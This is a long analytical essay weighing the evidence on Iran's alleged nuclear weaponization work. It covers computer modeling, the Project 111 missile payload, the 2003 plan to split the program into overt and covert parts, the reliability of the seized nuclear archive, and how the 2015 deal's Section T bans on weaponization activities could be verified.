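Modeling a nuclear weapon uses two kinds of calculation. Neutron calculations track neutrons through a material to determine whether a chain reaction will keep going, and reactor designers do them routinely. Hydrodynamic calculations predict how materials move under an explosion, and arms makers use them to design shaped charges, the hollow explosives that pierce armor.

The IAEA accepted that both kinds of Iranian papers might be ordinary research, but noted that a team could develop computer codes for shaped charges and later adapt the codes to nuclear explosives.

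The studies that two member states attributed to Iran in 2008 and 2009 combined the two methods. They applied neutron calculations to a nuclear core under compression and estimated the size of the resulting explosion. Neither reactor research nor conventional weapons work, the usual explanations, accounts for this combination, because explosives do not compress a reactor core and a conventional munition has no chain reaction. A country preparing to survive a nuclear attack might want to model an explosion's effects, but it would have little reason to begin by modeling the inside of the bomb, and Iran did not offer that explanation.

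The overlap in methods makes open publications hard to interpret. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024) selected 157 recent Iranian papers from several hundred and concluded that Iran was probably breaking the 2015 deal's ban on simulating nuclear explosive devices. Many of the papers used an export-controlled neutron code from Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory. But many Western universities also use the code, and some of the Iranian papers concern Iran's own research reactors.

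The survey has no comparison group and covers papers chosen for their relevance to weapons, so it cannot show that Iran publishes more of this work than a country with reactors and no interest in a bomb. It also suggests that these papers may be only a small part of the work, since a weapons team would keep its own codes secret. That may be true, but it means that finding few papers would not have counted against the survey's conclusion. The survey argues more persuasively that university research trains scientists whom a weapons program could later recruit, whether or not the scientists know it.

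### Requests for help

Member states also told the agency that Iran had tried to acquire modeling skills. In 1997 Iranian representatives allegedly asked an institute in a nuclear-weapon state for courses on neutron calculations and on shock waves in metals. Iran replied in 2008 that there was no evidence for this claim. In 2005 SADAT, the successor to the AMAD Plan, allegedly planned a center for hydrodynamic calculations and a databank on how materials behave under extreme conditions.

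These activities are dual-use, but the work described in another report from 2005 is not. According to a member state, a senior SADAT official asked Shahid Beheshti University for help with calculations on a solid sphere of uranium compressed by explosives. Researchers there had published papers on neutrons, so a weapons team could plausibly have sought the university's help, but someone fabricating the request could just as plausibly have chosen it.

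### The thesis and the matching text

The agency raised the publications with Iran in October 2014. Iran said the neutron papers came from the work of one named person, who had written a doctoral thesis. In April 2015, Iran showed the agency the thesis, which was in Farsi.

The IAEA had compared the open publications with the studies it had received from member states. It noted "some similarity" between them, including matching text and some of the same dimensions and other parameters. It did not publish the matching passages or say how many there were.

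A thesis is a good explanation for a series of academic papers, but it does not explain why similar text appeared in studies of a nuclear device. The academic may have worked on both, or a weapons team may have borrowed from the published papers without the academic's knowledge. A forger could also have copied from the papers to make false documents look Iranian.

The agency reported a match only between the member states' documents and the open publications, which anyone could have copied. A match with something no outsider could have read, such as an unpublished part of the thesis, would be much stronger evidence because a forger would have needed access to it.

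Iran was less forthcoming about explosives modeling. In August 2015 it wrote that hydrodynamic modeling had conventional military uses and that these were irrelevant to the agency's concern. In later meetings it declined to discuss the work, saying it had strong conventional military dimensions. Governments have good reasons to keep munitions research from foreigners, but Iran had been willing to show the agency's experts its multipoint initiation device, which it also described as a conventional military project. It offered nothing comparable on modeling, so the agency could not test Iran's explanation.

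### "Incomplete and fragmented"

The agency's 2015 verdict was that Iran had modeled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, in incomplete and fragmented work.

The evidence for the earlier period has improved since then. The Institute for Science and International Security's *From Iran's Nuclear Archive* (2019) reproduces an organization chart of Project 110, the AMAD Plan's warhead project. The chart shows simulation as one of the project's four main components. The archive also contains a simulation of a nuclear explosion, which Gorwitz and colleagues reproduce.

 

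The finding for 2005 to 2009 still depends mainly on information from member states. Between its two reports, the agency received more such information, including an account of a 2009 project on the behavior of relevant materials. This is a weak basis for turning an allegation into a finding, even though Iran did little more than deny it.

"Fragmented" could describe the work itself or the agency's evidence of it. A few scientists working without a common plan would produce scattered calculations, which fits the agency's conclusion that there was no coordinated effort after 2003. But the agency would also have only fragments if intelligence services passed on selected files.

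In 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran leaked one of the files, a diagram, to the press. According to the Associated Press (2012), a diplomat it considered neutral confirmed that the IAEA had cited the diagram in 2011. It plots the energy of a nuclear explosion over time, and a number in its Farsi title suggests that it belongs to a series. Albright thought that it looked genuine, that the explosion was too large for a practical first design, and that the purpose was more "to understand the process" than to draw up a blueprint. If he is right, somebody in Iran was studying weapons physics in 2008 or 2009, which falls short of designing a particular weapon.

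### Project 111

The missile work is much better documented. According to the alleged studies documentation, engineers spent 2002 and 2003 working out how to put a new spherical payload into the Shahab 3's re-entry vehicle, the part that comes back down through the atmosphere. They used commercial software to model at least 14 successive versions of the payload chamber and its contents, checking whether each would survive launch and flight. Workshops made prototype parts. The engineers also considered physical stress tests and made limited preparations for assembling the components.

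Related work dealt with a firing system that had to keep the payload safe until the missile reached its target, then set it off in the air or when it hit the ground.

The engineers do not seem to have finished this work. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009) includes the judgment that Iran could not yet fit a nuclear payload into the missile with any confidence that it would work. The firing system also needed a sturdier unit before it could produce an airburst safely and reliably.

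Most of these tasks would arise with any new payload, since a conventional warhead also has to survive the flight. The IAEA accepted that the activities might be relevant to a non-nuclear payload. SpaceWar's *US Briefs On Alleged Iranian Nuclear Warhead Work* cites diplomats who said the documents did not identify the round container as a nuclear warhead and the blueprints showed no uranium or plutonium core. The agency therefore had to infer what the container was for.

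### The elimination table

The agency assessed the missile payload by elimination. At a briefing in February 2008, it presented a chart that it later attached to the 2011 annex. The chart lists six possible payloads: biological, chemical, conventional high explosive, electromagnetic pulse (a device that disables electronics), satellite and nuclear. The agency rated each one from "likely" to "impossible" against six features of the documents, and then against the whole package.

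The chart gives no reasons for the ratings. The right-hand column below lists the probable reasons, but only the airburst entry comes from an account of the briefing.

| Feature in the documents | Probable reasoning |
|---|---|
| Size and weight | The payload has to match what the engineers were told to fit |
| High-voltage generator | Suits fast electrical detonators; a satellite has no obvious need for one |
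| Explosion in the air | The planned height does not suit conventional, chemical or biological payloads |
| Several detonators | Suits an implosion device; opening a container should take fewer |
| No way to release the load, and no antenna | A satellite needs both |
| Deep shaft in a sketch of a test | Suits an underground nuclear test |

Most of the features are compatible with more than one payload. The method works because each feature rules out different payloads or makes them less likely, and only the nuclear payload fits all the features.

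The height of the explosion seems to have been much of the evidence that the payload was nuclear. Iran Nuclear Watch's *ISIS Publishes IAEA Nuclear Briefing Notes* (2008) quotes a summary of a diplomat's unofficial notes, according to which the height ruled out conventional, chemical and biological warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran papers imply atomic subterfuge* reports Heinonen's suggestion that the height made sense only for a nuclear warhead.

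In Arms Control Wonk's *Briefings on Iran's Weaponization Work* (2008), Jeffrey Lewis noted that the press had already reported this detail in March 2005 and that a US official had briefed the agency on it. He attached an "echo chamber warning" to the claim that several intelligence agencies had supplied corroborating evidence. If those intelligence agencies were repeating the same documents, the height still had only one source.

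Two other features are weaker evidence than they look. A missing antenna or release mechanism rules out a satellite only if the drawings are complete, and engineers working on a prototype may add such parts later. The shaft belongs to a test sketch rather than to the missile drawings, so it is evidence about the payload only if both concern the same device.

The agency's experts may have been less certain than the chart suggests. In the internal paper, which they probably wrote some months after the briefing, they called the payload "quite likely to be nuclear." In 2011 the agency wrote that it could rule out every other payload that might be expected to explode in the air. It had made this assessment with experts from countries that had not supplied the information, but those experts were still working from the suppliers' documents.

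### What Iran conceded

A process of elimination can also fail if the list of candidates omits the correct one. Iran was well placed to name a missing candidate, since it knew its own missiles and had offered ordinary uses for its detonators. Iran conceded in May 2008 that the information, if true, would describe a weapons program, which is therefore good evidence that the agency had read the documents correctly.

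The concession left authenticity open, and the agency's officials sometimes made the same reservation. According to a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop, one of them, Nackaerts, said the alleged studies pointed to a nuclear payload "if correct."

A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose an inspector is 95 percent sure that the payload is nuclear if the documents are genuine, but only 70 percent sure that they are. Leaving all other evidence aside, the probability that Iran was really working on a nuclear payload is:

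0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665

That is about 67 percent. Even a flawless elimination would raise it only to 70 percent, so the inspector would gain far more from checking whether the documents were authentic than from studying the payload further.

### The workshops

The 2015 road map gave the agency one chance to make such a check. The documents described three workshops where Project 111 had allegedly made components and models. On September 30, Iran showed the agency a short video of each. Iran said it had filmed two from the inside and the third only from the outside, because that workshop had gone out of business. On October 15, agency staff visited the two that were still operating.

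Both workshops matched the documents, which makes the documents somewhat more credible because a mismatch was possible. But the agency had already written in 2011 that the workshops were known to exist, and a forger might have known that too. The match in features and capabilities is more useful evidence because those details would have been harder for an outsider to learn.

A shop that can make parts for a mock-up warhead can also make parts for many other things, and the agency reported no components or records from Project 111 at either place.

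### The payload in the archive

The nuclear archive bears more directly on the payload's purpose. It includes a drawing of a Shahab 3 re-entry vehicle with a "load" inside, which Albright and colleagues think is probably a nuclear warhead. The label is as vague as those in the earlier documents. (The only publicly shown Project 111 drawing has a cone-shaped warhead, according to Israel Defense's *Within Striking Distance*, so the archive does not dispose of Porter's objection about the outdated shape.)

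A more explicit planning document from 2003 lists a system for a static test, a second system that would meet Project 111's flight requirements, and a Shahab 3 warhead equipped with the second system. An Israeli summary calls the last item a nuclear warhead, although the word "nuclear" does not appear in the translated entry. Elsewhere, however, the document refers to an existing timetable for building nuclear weapons. If the document is genuine, it is enough to identify the payload as nuclear without the elimination table.

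## The 2003 plan to divide the work into open and secret parts

The planning document that points to a nuclear warhead for the Shahab 3 came out of a reorganization of Project 110, the AMAD Plan's warhead project, in the late summer of 2003. Other papers in the nuclear archive describe how, during this reorganization, the project's managers decided which work they could do openly and which they had to hide. The managers had to guess what an inspector would accept as innocent.

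### The halt order

According to information that member states gave the IAEA, senior Iranian officials stopped the AMAD Plan "rather abruptly" in late 2003 because they were worried about the security situation in Iraq and neighboring countries. US forces had taken Baghdad that spring. Staff stayed on to write up what each project had achieved. Iran then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces, leaving little evidence of the work.

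Arnold and colleagues suggest several other possible reasons for the order. Inspectors had begun visiting Natanz, talks were opening with Britain, France and Germany, and members of the clandestine supply network were giving secrets to the Americans. All of these are reasons to fear discovery, but that fear could lead a government either to stop the work or to hide it better, so we cannot infer from the motive which Iran did.

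The reorganization began before the halt order. Albright and colleagues report that a Project 110 technical committee met eight times in August and September 2003, following new instructions from the defense minister, Shamkhani. The meetings led to a document titled "Re-Planning 110 According to New Instructions," which divided the work into an overt part with a regular structure and a covert part with a secret structure and goals.

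### Cover stories, traces and portability

The managers' first rule was that overt work needed a cover story outsiders would believe. According to the minutes, a Dr. Majid said that overt activities were "those that could be explained as part of something else," so that the project "would have an excuse for them." The overt work still served the warhead project, since its task was to "prepare and develop the foundation."

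A Dr. Masoud said that neutron research had to be secret because "we cannot excuse such activities as defensive" and "we have no explanation for them." The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019) identifies him as Masoud Ali Mohammadi, a physicist at the University of Tehran. His use of the word "defensive" suggests that a conventional military purpose also counted as a cover story. Such a story has the added advantage that a defense ministry can decline to discuss the details, as Iran did in 2015 when the IAEA asked about explosives modeling.

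Dr. Masoud made an exception for the "development of methods and facilities," which he thought could be overt. This may be why Arnold and colleagues give better neutron measurement as an example of work that Iran continued openly. Many laboratories need neutron detectors, so the managers could explain why they had the instruments, though not what they wanted to measure.

The re-planning document also split the covert work into "contaminating" and "non-contaminating" tasks, and put the contaminating ones last. Albright and colleagues take "contaminating" to mean work with nuclear material that inspectors might detect. Iran had just learned how sensitive the IAEA's sampling was. In the spring of 2003 the agency found particles of highly enriched uranium at several places, after Iran had said that it used no nuclear material in its homemade centrifuges. At Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge workshop,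 new tiles and fresh paint had only partly covered the evidence. By leaving the contaminating tasks until last, the managers could get a good deal done before inspectors could find any traces.

The document's third rule was that staff should pay attention to portability in order to "stay clear both of espionage and to leave no identifiable traces." Albright and colleagues infer that Iran probably had mobile containers in mind, which is plausible.

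The need for portability favored small laboratories over large plants. At Parchin, Iran had dug a tunnel complex for shaping uranium metal into weapon components. Israeli officials told the Harvard group that Iran had bought the equipment but had not installed it when the order to stop came. Iran could not have moved or explained such a plant, so the plant failed all three rules.

The managers did not expect to lose staff. According to the minutes, Mohammad-Mehdi Hadavi, a defense ministry official, said that "the amount of personnel in the overt and covert parts will not decrease." Each sub-project was to supervise its own overt and covert parts.

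### University institutes under common leadership

The re-planning document proposed two new university centers, an Institute for Applied Physics and a Center for Shock and Explosion Technology Research. The plan also included an existing chemical engineering and materials center at Malek Ashtar University. The two new centers would have no formal link to Project 110 and belong administratively to a university or a new institute. But their supervisor would have to be appointed in accordance with Project 110's "executor," a title that might also mean "commander."

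An inspector who visited such a center would find real academics doing publishable research and an ordinary organization chart. The evidence of a connection to the secret work would be who had chosen the director.

In 2011 the IAEA described a similar arrangement under SADAT, the AMAD Plan's first successor. SADAT's centers did overt work with conventional military applications, some of which also had possible nuclear uses, and drew on university laboratories and students. Intelligence sources leaked to *The Times* of London a December 2005 memo, purportedly from Fakhrizadeh to the heads of twelve SADAT departments. The newspaper reported that he also reprimanded them in another letter because staff had used the real names of military scientists. If these papers are genuine, Iran carried out at least the organizational part of the plan.

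Iran told the agency in 2004 that an Institute of Applied Physics was at the Lavisan-Shian site in 2002, and that the main aim there was to use universities for the Ministry of Defense's education and research needs. This supports part of the archive's account without relying on Israel. But the 2003 document proposes to establish an institute that, by Iran's account, already existed. The managers may have meant to re-establish it elsewhere, or they may have meant a different institute, since several Iranian universities have one with that name.

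### The razing of Lavisan-Shian

Iran began clearing Lavisan-Shian within months of the meetings. According to Albright and colleagues, it demolished about half a dozen industrial buildings, scraped the ground and later built a sports complex there. Inspectors gained access by mid-2004, but Iran would not let them sample the building material it had removed.

A sports complex fits Iran's explanation that it was returning the land to the municipality, but that explanation doesn't account for the refusal to let inspectors examine the rubble, which a city that wanted the land would have no reason to keep from them. The IAEA wrote in 2011 that events such as this clearance had increased its concerns. In a June 2025 resolution, its board said that Iran had repeatedly "sanitized locations," as quoted in Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

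The rule about traces would explain the urgency at Lavisan-Shian, because the agency has since concluded that Iran drilled and processed uranium metal there in 2003. It explains less well why the explosives chambers at Parchin were still intact in 2007, since Albright and colleagues believe that Iran had tested a uranium neutron initiator there. One possible reason for the difference is that Western intelligence agencies already knew about Lavisan-Shian but did not learn of the chambers until several years later.

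### Where managers and inspectors drew the same line

The managers' first rule divides the work almost exactly as the IAEA did when it separated dual-use from weapons-specific activities. The table compares the two.

| Work | Managers in 2003 | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron measurement | Overt | Dual-use, with ordinary scientific uses |
| Neutron research for the warhead | Covert, for lack of a cover story | Close to weapons-specific; Iran proposed no other use for the initiator |
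| Shock and explosion research | Overt, at a university center | Dual-use, and common in munitions research |
| Completing the weapons | Covert | Weapons-specific |
| Work that leaves nuclear traces | Covert, and last in order | Detectable by sampling, whatever its purpose |

If the papers are genuine, the agreement on the first four rows is good evidence that the distinction is real. Inspectors and concealers put the same work in the weapons-specific class, even though inspectors want that class to be as large as possible and concealers want it to be small.

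In its 2015 answers, Iran explained its detonators but denied any work on the initiator, which also fits the managers' rule. This match does not help authenticate the minutes, because the IAEA had published the answers more than two years before Israel revealed the archive.

Unlike the other rows, the last one does not depend on purpose. Iran had to declare its nuclear material whatever it was for, so a single particle found where none had been declared could expose the project even if the managers had a good cover story.

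The managers also had no category for ordinary civilian work, the inspectors' third class, because everything they were sorting belonged to a warhead project. They wanted their dual-use work to pass for civilian work, so they chose work with a credible academic purpose for the university centers. An inspector who found such a purpose there would therefore have learned very little.

The line they drew between open and secret work also depended on which civilian excuses were available. If drilling companies start to use a type of detonator, officials hiding a weapons program can move detonator research from the secret list to the open one without changing the research itself.

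### How far to trust the papers

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, took the files from a warehouse in Tehran's Shorabad district on the night of January 31, 2018. Ynet's *Iran's great nuclear deception* reports that the room held 32 large safes and that the agents had time for fewer than ten. They left with about 55,000 pages and more than 180 discs. The head of Mossad had decided to take the originals instead of photographing them, partly so that Iran could not call them forgeries.

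Iran called the files Israel seized forgeries, even though Israel had the originals. Having the originals helps establish authenticity only if analysts can examine the paper and handwriting, and most outside analysts saw copies or slides. Israel gave complete copies of the files to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that American and British intelligence officials consider the files genuine. Their view should count for more than that of analysts who saw only extracts, although the think tank does not name the officials.

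Israel also influenced what outsiders saw by choosing which safes to open and which material to show. Estimates of how much of the archive it took range from 20 to 50 percent. The Harvard group wrote that it could not judge whether the archive also held exculpatory material.

Of the two main papers on the reorganization, the re-planning document is more reliable than the minutes. Albright's institute had the Farsi text of the re-planning document and checked Israel's translation with a professional translator. For the minutes, Israel supplied its own translation of selected remarks without the Farsi original. The re-planning document is the source for the overt and covert parts, the rules on traces and portability, and the university centers, while the most quotable lines, including the one about having "no explanation" for neutron research, come from the minutes.

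Ynet also gives a different account of the remarks. It reports that Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani made his call to distinguish overt from covert activities in a letter to Fakhrizadeh dated March 3, 2003, whereas Albright and colleagues place it in the minutes of the August and September meetings. Ynet dates the "part of something else" remark to January 9 and attributes the statement about personnel to another physicist, not Hadavi.

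Someone may have swapped the day and month in one case, since January 9 written in figures can also be read as September 1, but a swap would not explain March 3. January and early March were before the invasion of Iraq, so if Ynet's dates are right, the managers were discussing concealment before the events that supposedly caused the halt. The two versions agree on the substance of the remarks, so the minutes are better evidence of what the managers thought than of who said what, or when.

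The Harvard group's account does not independently confirm the institute's, because both relied on Israeli officials. Physical evidence is more useful. According to a source cited in Israel Hayom's *How Mossad stole Iran's nuclear playbook* (2025), the archive revealed several sites previously unknown to Israel. Inspectors have since found uranium at places Iran had not declared, and Iran attributes its presence to sabotage. If the archive led inspectors to any of those places, that would be strong evidence that the archive as a whole is genuine, though it would not show that Israel translated every remark correctly.

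### A halt or a disguise

On one reading, Iran stopped its weapons program in late 2003 and some scientists carried on with leftover research. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted the program. In 2015, the IAEA wrote that the activities after 2003 "were not part of a coordinated effort." The IAEA (2018) repeated this assessment after Israel presented the archive, and in 2025 it still dated the end of the structured program to the early 2000s.

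Albright and colleagues take the other view, that the halt was a disguise and the program continued on a smaller scale. They say that Israel, Britain, France and Germany had also believed the work continued. Their best evidence is the re-planning document, which describes the covert work as "directed towards the completion of the existing timetable of building nuclear weapons."

In a paper dated October 25, 2003, Fakhrizadeh wrote that "the general aim is to announce the closure of Project Amad" and that "special activities" would continue under the title of scientific know-how development. Nine days earlier, Rouhani had promised the IAEA full disclosure.

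That paper suggests how the disguise could have misled foreign intelligence services. If Iran announced the closure to its own staff, any number of sources could have sincerely reported it. US analysts could then have been misled even if, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) reasoned, they would not have risked trusting only one or two sources who might be part of an Iranian deception.

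Still, all these papers are plans, and the re-planning document predates the halt order. The managers may have been trying to save their project from a political decision that then went further than they wanted. Arnold and colleagues could not tell from what they saw of the archive, which largely ends in the mid-2000s, whether Iran's leaders approved the continued work or technical experts decided on it themselves.

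The Harvard group takes a position between the two readings, calling the halt a "partial stop work order" that ended the large-scale work while coordinated research continued to fill technical gaps. This seems the most reasonable interpretation, because there is fairly strong evidence that managers planned to continue in disguise but much weaker evidence that they carried out the covert part of the plan.

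Much of the evidence cited in this dispute is consistent with either view of whether Iran had given up on a weapon. A government that had given up might still raze a contaminated site to hide past work, and it might still keep its files. Open university research doesn't settle the question either, because the managers designed it to look the same in both cases.

It would be much more informative to find signs that Iran had begun the "contaminating" stage after 2003, a budget or timetable for the covert part, or evidence that the later projects depended on one another. For example, if the groups that did the computer modeling after 2005 were supplying results to a neutron group, it would be hard to call the work uncoordinated.

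The disputed two-page neutron paper that *The Times* published in 2009 would be evidence of this kind if authentic. Albright and colleagues date it to 2007 and note that it closely follows the 2003 rules. It proposes mobile laboratories, a substitute material to avoid uranium contamination, and agreements with universities for work that could be done openly, and it reserves the rest for "trustworthy personnel within the organisation." The paper appeared eight years before the raid, so its author cannot have copied the rules from the seized files, but an intelligence service might have learned of them another way.

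The part of the archive that Israel left behind or interviews with the people who attended the meetings might settle the question. One attendee, Abbasi-Davani, became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization in 2011 and met Amano in Vienna that September to discuss the IAEA's open questions. With inspections in Iran almost at a standstill, the IAEA is unlikely to get such evidence soon.

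## Section T and the legal status of weaponization work

Even if every document about Iran's modeling of a nuclear device is genuine, it is unclear whether the modeling broke international law. Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, or to seek or receive help in manufacturing them, but the treaty does not define "manufacture." Safeguards agreements deal with nuclear material, which modeling does not use. The 2015 nuclear deal filled part of this gap with Section T, a list of four kinds of weaponization work that Iran promised not to do.

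### The meaning of "manufacture"

The best-known interpretation of "manufacture" comes from William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency during the treaty negotiations. In a July 1968 statement to the Senate, which the Congressional Research Service reprints, he repeated the answer American negotiators had given when asked what the term covered. Facts indicating that an activity's purpose was "the acquisition of a nuclear explosive device" would "tend to show non-compliance." His examples were building a prototype and producing components "which could only have relevance" to such a device. He added that the United States thought a comprehensive definition was impossible.

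Foster also listed work that would not in itself be a violation if it was under safeguards, such as enriching uranium for a peaceful program or studying plutonium metal. All of these examples involve nuclear material. His statement therefore gives clear guidance on a prototype bomb and on an enrichment plant, but much less on the work in between, which is most of what the IAEA later asked Iran about.

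Foster's test applies whether or not the work uses uranium. A neutron initiator is a component relevant only to a nuclear explosive device, so building one would count as manufacture. Making a detonator would violate the treaty if it was for a bomb but not if it was for an oil well. A computer model of a nuclear device is harder to classify because it is not a component, and a government could claim that it wanted to understand such weapons rather than acquire one.

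Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, starts from the wording of the treaty instead. An Arms Control Association review of his book quotes the rule he relies on, that a treaty "shall be interpreted in good faith in accordance with the ordinary meaning" of its terms. This rule favors a narrow reading of Article II, because to manufacture a weapon ordinarily means to build one. Calculations and experiments would then be legal research, and making a detonator would not count as manufacturing a nuclear weapon. Iran took a similar position in January 2016, when it wrote that the treaty had never prohibited research on dual-use technologies.

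The rule Joyner cites also requires interpreters to consider a treaty's context and purpose, which supports the opposing view. A treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would achieve little if a state could legally complete every step in building one except the last.

Supporters of a narrow reading also cite American officials. The Washington Examiner's *Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?*, an opinion article, quotes Secretary of State Dean Rusk as saying that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted." It adds that Iran ratified the treaty without reservations and never disputed Washington's original understanding of it. But that understanding included Foster's purpose test, so this argument supports the broad reading at least as well.

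James Acton, a physicist who had studied the negotiations for the verification research group VERTIC, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008) that the negotiators eventually agreed on Foster's criteria. He cited the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat's view that nobody had challenged them since. This makes the broad reading the better supported of the two. But Acton also considers it impossible in practice to determine whether a state's intentions are peaceful. That may be too pessimistic, since the 2003 re-planning document, if genuine, states its purpose outright, although inspectors seldom obtain such documents.

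The US State Department applied the broad reading in 2005 and concluded that Iran was violating Article II. It inferred Iran's purpose from "the totality of the facts," including the program's secrecy, hidden purchasing channels and weak economic justification. One of the department's warning signs was a nuclear program with little coherence for peaceful purposes "but great coherence for weapons purposes." The IAEA later took a similar approach when it judged the detonators and related items as a system. According to the Congressional Research Service, not all experts accept that a state's apparent intentions can establish a violation.

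In 2016 the department reported that the issues behind its finding had been resolved. The IAEA had just concluded that Iran ran a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. On the broad reading, that conclusion makes a past violation more likely, so the department probably meant that it no longer saw a continuing one.

The disagreement has no obvious resolution because the treaty has no procedure for deciding whether a member has violated it. The Security Council has never declared Iran in violation. The IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and June 2025, but both findings concerned Iran's safeguards agreement.

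### Investigating without nuclear material

ElBaradei told the board in February 2006 that "absent some nexus to nuclear material," the agency's authority to investigate possible weapons work was limited.

Iran had already tried to use this limit. Ford (2012) recounts in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* that Iran at first denied the agency had jurisdiction to inspect the Kalaye Electric workshop, because all the nuclear material in the country had been declared. Inspectors later found particles of enriched uranium there. Iran's argument was circular, because inspectors often cannot know whether a site has held undeclared material until they visit it. If a denial were enough to keep them out, the state would decide what they could inspect.

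The agency can respond to a refusal by calling for a special inspection, which may take inspectors to places the state has not declared. The board may have to approve it. According to a 1991 IAEA document, one possible trigger is plausible information that the state has nuclear material outside safeguards, if the state has not adequately explained that information. The Congressional Research Service expects the board to be more willing to approve an inspection if the place is closely linked to nuclear material. The case for inspecting an office where physicists run calculations would therefore be weak.

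Much of what the agency wanted from Iran therefore went beyond its existing duties. In September 2005 the board urged Iran to give access to individuals, purchasing records, dual-use equipment and certain military workshops. Iran was not legally obliged to agree. Between 2006 and 2010, however, the Security Council adopted resolutions that required Iran to cooperate fully with the IAEA's investigation. These resolutions gave Iran its clearest legal duty to answer questions about detonators and computer models.

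### The four activities

The negotiators of the 2015 deal avoided the argument over "manufacture" by listing specific activities. The deal's text is attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). In Section T, Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use any of the following, and not to fabricate the physical items among them.

| Subject of the ban | Exception | Class |
|---|---|---|
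| Computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices | None | Weapons-specific |
| Multipoint detonation systems suitable for a nuclear explosive device | Non-nuclear purposes, with approval and monitoring | Dual-use |
| Explosive diagnostic systems, such as high-speed and flash x-ray cameras, suitable for developing such a device | Non-nuclear purposes, with approval and monitoring | Dual-use |
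| Explosively driven neutron sources and specialized materials for them | None | Weapons-specific |

Approval had to come from the Joint Commission, a body made up of Iran, the six powers and the European Union.

The exceptions cover dual-use work but not weapons-specific work. Oil exploration laboratories use multipoint detonation systems, and many researchers need to photograph explosions, so a complete ban would have stopped legitimate work. Banning the other two activities put much less legitimate work at risk, because Iran had never proposed a civilian use for an explosively driven neutron source and denied having modeled a nuclear device at all.

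Under Section T, inspectors also did not have to prove what dual-use equipment was for. Having a detonation system "suitable for" a bomb without approval violated the deal, whatever Iran wanted it for. A cover story of the kind the AMAD Plan's managers had wanted would not have excused equipment that Iran had failed to submit for approval. But an approved project could still have maintained skills useful for weapons work, and the deal's members would have had to judge whether its stated purpose was real.

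Section T covers less than the IAEA's 2011 annex: it does not mention single detonators, fitting a payload to a missile or preparing a nuclear test. But it has no end date, whereas the preceding section's ban on other methods of enriching uranium was to last ten years. According to Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, supporters of the deal often said Section T would still matter after the main limits eased.

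### The dispute over verification

In September 2017 Amano told Reuters that "our tools are limited" for verifying Section T. He said that in other parts of the deal Iran had promised to submit declarations, put activities under safeguards or allow access, but that he saw no such commitment in Section T. VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* also reports Russia's view that the IAEA had no authority over Section T because the section does not mention the agency. The agency and Western governments disagreed.

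The text gives some support to Russia's position. In the section just before Section T, Iran agrees to "permit IAEA access" to verify its enrichment research, but Section T has no equivalent sentence. Its two exceptions require monitoring without naming who should do it.

But the rest of the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), makes Russia's conclusion hard to accept. The Security Council asked the IAEA to verify all of Iran's nuclear-related commitments, and the Carnegie Endowment (2017) pointed out that these include Section T. The procedure for access to undeclared sites, in Section Q, covers "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA" as well as nuclear material, and a banned detonation system would clearly qualify as such an activity. The IAEA had also stated in August 2017 that it was verifying Section T.

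Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, accused "some countries" of trying to shield Iran from inspections and said that without inspections the deal was "an empty promise." The Carnegie Endowment noted that she was criticizing Russia, not accusing Iran of doing any of the banned work. Russia had long worried that the IAEA was exceeding its mandate, so it had a reason to object other than protecting Iran.

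Amano's point differed from Russia's, since an agency can have the authority to verify a promise and still lack good means of doing so. Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, reported that the agency thought it could carry out 90 to 95 percent of its Section T work under the Additional Protocol. The rest concerned situations that had not yet arisen, and Blanc thought Section Q could deal with them. But the estimate measures how much of the work the agency had the powers to do, not how likely it was to catch a violation.

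The IAEA's technical managers reportedly wanted two additional tools. One was a list of technical specifications showing which equipment fell under Section T. Blanc argued that this could backfire, because Iran would then know that equipment just below the thresholds was allowed, and inspectors would have less freedom to pursue suspicious circumstances. The objection is serious, but without a list Iran could argue that a particular camera was not "suitable" for weapons work and so did not need approval.

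The other tool was a baseline declaration, in which Iran would list its past work and existing equipment in the banned categories. *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal* (Manson, 2017) reported that Amano favored this. Blanc replied that the deal did not require such a declaration and that Iran's would almost certainly be incomplete and misleading. He is probably right about that, but inspectors can use even a misleading declaration by comparing it with later evidence. For example, the uranium analyses that Iran gave the agency in 2003 later helped inspectors trace undeclared metal at Lavisan-Shian to the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory.

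### Checking a ban on computer models

Section Q set out how inspectors could get into a disputed site. The IAEA first had to explain its concerns and ask for clarification. If it was not satisfied, it could request access in writing, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the matter. If they had not agreed within 14 days of the request, the Joint Commission had up to 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or with the votes of five of its eight members. Iran then had 3 days to carry it out:

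14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days

Hibbs and Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, thought that 24 days would not be enough to remove the traces of nuclear material from a site. They were less confident about small, portable equipment that had never touched such material. Computer files are even easier to hide, since a modeling group could copy its work and erase the machines in an afternoon. Section Q also gives access to "locations," and a computer model can be moved from one location to another.

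Finding the software would not show whether Iran had violated Section T either, because neutron and explosives codes are dual-use. Inspectors would need to know what the users had calculated with them, which could mean reading files on a defense ministry's computers. In 2015, Iran had refused even to discuss its explosives modeling, and Section Q barred access requests aimed at interfering with military activities.

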